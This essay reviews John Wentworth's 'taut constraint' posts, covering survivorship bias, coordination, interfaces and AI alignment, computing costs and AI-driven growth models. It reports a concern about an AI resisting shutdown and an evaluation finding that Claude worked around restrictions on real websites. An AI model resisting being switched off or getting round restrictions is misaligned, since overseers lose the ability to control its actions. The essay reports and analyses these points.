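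Those methods were hardly a day's common sense. In one worked example, 400 planes go out and 20 are lost. Of the 380 that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Assume that enemy fire brought down every lost plane, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability *q*. If the bullets had been harmless dummies, every plane would have come back, and the 8% of planes seen with one hit would have been 8%/*q*. The 5% seen with two hits would have been 5%/*q*², and so on. Together these groups must make up the 20% of planes that did not come back untouched:

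0.080/*q* + 0.050/*q*² + 0.010/*q*³ + 0.005/*q*⁴ + 0.005/*q*⁵ = 0.20

The solution is about 0.85, so roughly 15% of hits brought down a plane, and Wald could estimate this without seeing a single wreck.

The legend also fits Wentworth's conclusion badly, because its taut constraint is theory rather than data. An input's shadow price is the value of one more unit, not the input's total cost. The officers already had the data and were about to draw the wrong conclusion from it. Another hundred planes would have shown the same pattern, whereas a day of Wald's time changed the answer.

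### Data after the internet

Wentworth argues that the internet has made data cheap and left theory as the bottleneck. Biologists have vast amounts of data on genes, proteins and metabolism, but he finds their record of turning it into cures "underwhelming". He would bet that all the data needed in principle to cure Alzheimer's disease is already online. Economists have plenty of data on prices, trade and taxes, but mostly study a few datasets or coarse totals. Data science appeared about a decade after the internet took off, when companies had a lot of data and didn't know how to use it.

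Data science is the best evidence of the three, because companies were paying for the input that Wentworth says had become scarce. Slow progress in biology is ambiguous evidence, because the cheap data may be the wrong data, and a cure may depend on measurements that are still expensive, such as following living brains over decades. The bet on Alzheimer's doesn't help decide whether this is so. As one reader remarked, the claim is weak if using the data effectively requires a superintelligence with unlimited computing power.

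Another reader objected that data still takes a lot of work to use, because someone has to sort it before any pattern appears. Wentworth agreed that there is a step between collecting data and building a gears-level model.

Wentworth once worked on an app whose daily sign-ups seemed to vary at random. If users decide independently, the typical variation is about the square root of the total, so 10,000 sign-ups a day (an invented figure) should vary by about 100. The real variation was far larger, so something had to be affecting many users at once. Overloaded servers were preventing people from signing up. The company already had the counts but needed a little theory to make use of them. Wentworth expects more such easy gains from broad surveys that used to be impractical, such as skimming several years of a field's abstracts or reading the Wikipedia page of every country.

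### Who gets paid for coordinating

Travel and communication have also become cheap over the past fifty years, and a maker of doilies can now reach customers all over the world. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth points out that human brains have not changed to match. Coordination gets harder as groups grow because the number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. In a car dealership, for example, the marketing staff advertise particular cars without telling the salespeople, who are then confused when customers call about them. During the US invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, the army's radios could not reach the marines', so an officer had to find a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg in North Carolina. The dealership is the better example of coordination remaining scarce when communication is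 cheap, because the officer in Grenada lacked cheap communication.

Wentworth judges how taut the coordination constraint is by how much people earn from relaxing it. Entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers, who spend their days coordinating others, are typically very well paid, and those who handle more complicated cases tend to earn more. Google, Amazon, eBay and Uber became huge by matching people with websites, goods or drivers. He therefore predicts that freelancers will gain more from learning to find clients than from improving their craft, and that a business's profits will depend more on whether it can find its customers than on the quality of its product. He also expects large organizations to push people into standard roles, such as "lawyer" or "developer", because colleagues can deal with a role without knowing the person.

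A later review of the post gives other reasons why coordinators might earn so much. The work may be difficult, unpleasant or risky, or it may depend on other scarce things, such as personal contacts, credentials, charisma, land or legal privileges. If coordinating is merely unpleasant, employers who pay extra for it must still consider another coordinator worth the money, so the constraint is taut in Wentworth's sense. If a banker's income depends on a licence or personal contacts, those are the bottleneck, and teaching more people to coordinate will not help. The reviewer also classes coordination as one kind of interface, a broader category that Wentworth uses.

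Risk also creates survivorship bias, the problem Wald dealt with. A list of the most successful technology companies leaves out the matching services that failed, just as the officers' records left out the lost bombers. The survivors' profits are a poor measure too, because a marketplace that already has most of the buyers and sellers is hard to compete with. Wentworth's argument is about change, but he looks at pay on only one date. If cheap communication made coordination a more taut constraint, the extra pay for coordination should have grown as communication got cheaper. A fair test would follow that pay over several decades, among people with similar training and risks.

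### Can the general claim be wrong?

Wentworth concludes in the post on goods that "there will always be a taut constraint somewhere." This is a theorem for linear programs. If a plan left some of every input unused, the producer could make slightly more of something valuable, so the plan would not be the best one. The proof requires only that more output would be valuable and that inputs limit how much can be made.

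The readers who would drop out deny that they would want more. One of them complained that the bottleneck in publishing had moved from parchment to copying, then perhaps to writing, and must eventually disappear, since free reading online had left hardly any reason to pay anyone in the book trade. Wentworth could answer that such a reader still has limited time, but that would be true whatever happened to books, so it doesn't help predict what happens in publishing. Anyone who always finds a new scarcity in this way has made it true by definition that one exists.

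We can test whether a particular constraint has taken over. If status is the bottleneck, brand premiums should grow faster on goods other people see, such as shoes and phones, than on hidden ones such as water heaters. Household budgets should also shift toward things that are valuable because few people can have them. If the money goes to nursing and child care instead, the scarce input is working time. If theory limits biology, better analysis of existing data should produce treatments, and a run of cures from costly new measurements would count against Wentworth's claim. If coordination is the bottleneck, tools that make it easier should raise output and reduce what coordinators earn. If their pay stayed high after such tools spread, that would suggest licences or contacts as the cause.

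Wentworth describes status, theory and coordination as taut constraints in the same economy at about the same time. Several constraints can be taut at once, as in the car factory, but in that example shadow prices measured how taut each one was. Wentworth gives no such figures for these three. Without them, anyone who finds that better coordination tools did not raise output can always attribute the result to one of the other two constraints.

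## What becomes scarce when computing and AI become cheap

In March 2020 Wentworth published a post that applies the method to AI. Computing and information were getting cheaper, so he asked what would limit people if they cost almost nothing. He imagined software that had a perfect molecule-level model of the physical world and could answer any question about it. People would still have to say what they wanted. A model made of molecules has no entry for "cat" or "tree", because treating a cat as a single thing only makes the predictions less exact. Someone has to translate each wish into the model's terms, and Wentworth expected this translation to become the taut constraint. He considers it the central problem of AI alignment.

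One reader objected that no finite computer could hold such a model. Wentworth replied that he was describing a limit that software approaches but never reaches.

### A refrigerator with two controls

Wentworth calls any person, tool or method that does this translating an interface. His simplest example, in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* (2020), is a refrigerator the design writer Don Norman once owned. It had a freezer and a fresh-food compartment, with a control labelled for each, but only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so moving either changed both temperatures.

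For illustration, suppose the refrigerator produces 10 units of cooling and sends 60% to the freezer, so the freezer gets 6 units and the fresh food gets 4. An owner who wants 7 units for the freezer and still 4 for the fresh food must raise the total to 11 and the freezer's share to about 64%. Raising the total to 11 without changing the share gives the freezer 6.6 units and the fresh food 4.4, which leaves the freezer too warm and the fresh food too cold.

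A better label would solve Norman's problem with the refrigerator, because one sentence can explain how it works. Contract law and the tax code are too complicated to explain on a label, so people pay lawyers and accountants to translate for them. Wentworth expects the same problem to be vastly harder with neural networks, whose internal workings look nothing like a list of human wishes.

### The first instruction

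An AI can't do all the translating for us, because someone first has to tell it to translate our wishes, and that instruction also needs translating. Wentworth compares this to teaching English to a Korean speaker who doesn't know that a lesson is going on. The teacher can point at trees and say "tree" all day without the student realizing why. If the teacher could get one sentence across in Korean, "please learn this language", the student could learn the rest from examples. That makes the problem much smaller, but the AI can't help with the first sentence, and a mistake there spoils everything after it. Paying the student for correct translations doesn't avoid the problem, because the teacher would have to recognize a correct one.

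Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked this view but doubted that translation was the central problem. Shah worried more about an AI that pursues a goal and stops people from switching it off. If bad translation were the main danger, Shah would make AI systems act slowly and reversibly, a change Shah guessed would remove about 95% of the problems. People could then use that system to help design one that removed 99%, and repeat the process, unplugging the system and starting again if anything went wrong.

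Wentworth answered that most of the value and most of the danger lie in the 5% of problems that remain unsolved. From his experience of automation in industry, he expected that solving 95% of the problems would deliver less than 10% of the economic value, and perhaps less than 1%. Such a limited product might help its makers reach only 96%, then 96.5%, and never come close to a full solution. People also have to see errors to correct them, and testers seldom see rare ones. Waiting for a person to check each step is slow and makes everything expensive.

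The last few percent of reliability can matter a lot in a long job. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes only 0.6% of jobs without an error. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. But these figures apply only if a single error ruins the job. If someone can catch a bad step and repeat it, the 95% system is already useful. The disagreement therefore depends on how many errors people notice in time to undo them. Shah admitted he had only an intuition about this. Wentworth did not think failure was certain either, and put the chance that advanced AI would turn out aligned by default at 20% or more.

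### The 2020 forecasts

"Programming by example", in which software learns a task from examples instead of explicit rules, has spread beyond niche uses, although Wentworth doubted it would. Language models learn mainly by predicting text people have written, and by 2026 the general public was using them to write software, answer questions and draft documents.

Wentworth's mistake seems to come from imagining software that models molecules, for which translation is hardest. Language models instead learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as cats and trees. One reader came close to this objection in 2020, expecting an AI to learn concepts at many levels as humans do. Wentworth replied that an AI's concepts would match ours only where the structure of the world leads both to the same ones. Human text turned out to be another source of shared concepts,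 and it made the interface much better than he expected.

He did better a few months later, when OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. He predicted that people would put much more effort into prompts, the text that tells a model what to do, and they did. He also thought it would be hard to get a model that imitates human writing to do things no human can. If someone asked it for a cheap fusion generator, it might produce science-fiction jargon, because writing about such generators usually contains it. Developers have partly overcome this problem with further training that rewards models for correct answers instead of likely ones.

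An AI can understand a request and still not keep to it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Getting a machine to do what people want is still a problem, as Wentworth expected, but these may not be failures of translation. Claude may have misjudged what a restriction was for, or it may have understood the restriction and still put the task first. Wentworth distinguishes an AI that has a good model of what people want from one that acts on it. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which is the kind of correction Shah had in mind. Nobody can tell from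 such cases how many rare failures remain without knowing how many tasks went well.

Wentworth also predicted that augmented reality (AR), which adds digital objects to a view of the real world, would lag "dramatically" behind virtual reality (VR), which replaces the view. He reasoned that AR software has to interpret whatever is in the room, while a VR designer chooses what is there. He therefore expected AR to work best in controlled places such as factory floors. He was right about headsets. VR headsets have sold in the millions, while Microsoft sold its HoloLens AR headset mainly to businesses and stopped making it in 2024. But AR has reached hundreds of millions of people on phones, through face filters and the game *Pokémon Go*. Face filters are an easy case by his reasoning, because the software only has to find a face. Headset sales are weak evidence for his reasoning, because AR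 headsets also need bright transparent displays and light batteries, and these may have been the taut constraint.

### Is computing going slack?

Wentworth assumed that computing was becoming steadily more slack. He also thought it was less of a constraint than it seemed, since software should be able to match people without brute force. The unit price of computing has fallen. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. It also found that Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 for about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 price, after inflation. The price of using AI fell even faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though much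 of the progress at the frontier came from more expensive models.

Buyers responded to cheaper computing by spending more on it. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much capacity as it did a year earlier, spending on chips must have grown by about 68% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

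Computing has become less taut when measured by shadow price, because one more calculation costs less than it used to. It has become more taut when measured by cost share if it takes up a growing part of what buyers spend. Computing would be slack only if buyers had as much as they could use, and companies whose capital spending exceeds the cash from their operations have not reached that point.

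The rent on a particular chip is a cleaner measure because the product stays the same. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so the increase suggests a shortage. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus by late November. Two months is too short to show a trend, but the constraint's tautness can evidently change much faster than the long decline in unit prices suggests.

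### When money can buy expertise

In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), Wentworth argues that money cannot buy expertise that the buyer cannot recognize. If someone knew how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, Jeff Bezos could afford to pay them, but he couldn't pick them out from the thousands who wrongly claim to know how. Wentworth's historical example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a dairy farmer protected his family from it with cowpox.

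The smallpox example is weaker than it looks because doctors already had an older, riskier method, inoculation with smallpox itself. Catherine the Great had brought in an English doctor to inoculate her in 1768, so a rich ruler could find a real expert if the treatment had a record that outsiders could judge. One reviewer of the post distinguishes the claim that something money can't buy may become the bottleneck, which is hard to deny, from the stronger claim that knowledge is usually the bottleneck for anyone with enough money. Wentworth thinks knowledge starts to become a bottleneck at an income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he bases this only on his own experience and that of people he knows.

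Rudolf Laine, who writes about the economics of AI, expects money to buy results more effectively than ever once AI can replace human labour. Today, Laine argues, talented people are hard to identify, expensive to hire and often committed to projects of their own. Laine's example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX but fell far behind it. Laine says Blue Origin also had more money, which a reader disputed. With AI that can replace human labour, anyone with enough chips could run copies of a brilliant AI researcher, which would have no vision of its own to protect. Laine fears that this would entrench those who already have wealth and power.

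Because AI models can be copied, one reliable judgement about a model would serve all its buyers and remove much of the search. But Laine concedes that even specialists may struggle to tell which AI is best, and buyers would still have to judge its work. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, argues that AI also makes good work harder to recognize, because fluent text removes clues such as the clumsy wording that used to give away phishing emails and poor research.

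Computers can check mathematical proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but that takes much less work than checking the proof.

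Open-ended research has no such checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A buyer without their expertise might have accepted them. The sample is small, but the outcome fits Wentworth's argument, while the Lean proof fits Laine's.

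### Growth limited by the tasks AI doesn't speed up

One of Laine's readers reasoned that if AI makes results easy to buy, value will shift to the next bottleneck in production. Economists call such bottlenecks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He adds that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. This is close to Wentworth's point about interfaces.

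Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much total output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Elasticity σ | Gain if *s* is 2% (software) | Gain if *s* is one-third (half of all paid work) |
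|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

The top row is the case of the rigid book recipe. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and calculate that automating half of all paid work gives a gain of 18%. They hold everything else fixed, so the displaced workers produce nothing new. If those workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, labour there would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48%.

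In the full model, automation spreads to more tasks over time. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the workers who do the same tasks, as in US business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the gap for all tasks matches the computer industry's 9.5 points, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must always do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity at the rest raises output only about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do.

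These figures depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate were half as high, their minimum estimate of the gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

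*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work if it has enough computing, and that computing will grow without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as live performance, is supplementary and may stay with people. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing. Wages stay above zero because a worker saves the computing that a replacement would use, but labour's share of income falls toward zero.

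Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers about 10^21. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. If total computing grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match that in about 13 to 18 years, though equal numbers of operations need not mean equal ability. In Restrepo's model, computing limits long-run growth, whereas Wentworth expected it to stop being a bottleneck. If computing is the limit during the transition, wages adjust gradually, but if the missing input is algorithms, each new algorithm can displace workers abruptly.

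Wentworth wrote in a comment that he understood how technology changes production, but not how to model the feedback from production to further invention. Both models include this feedback. In Restrepo's, AI also does research, so output grows at 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of computing, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing grows 10% a year, output grows 15%. In Jones and Tonetti's, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Growth becomes explosive in their model once machines have taken over the last weak links, because a richer economy can buy more and better machines. This doesn't happen in Restrepo's model, where the growth of computing is fixed in advance.
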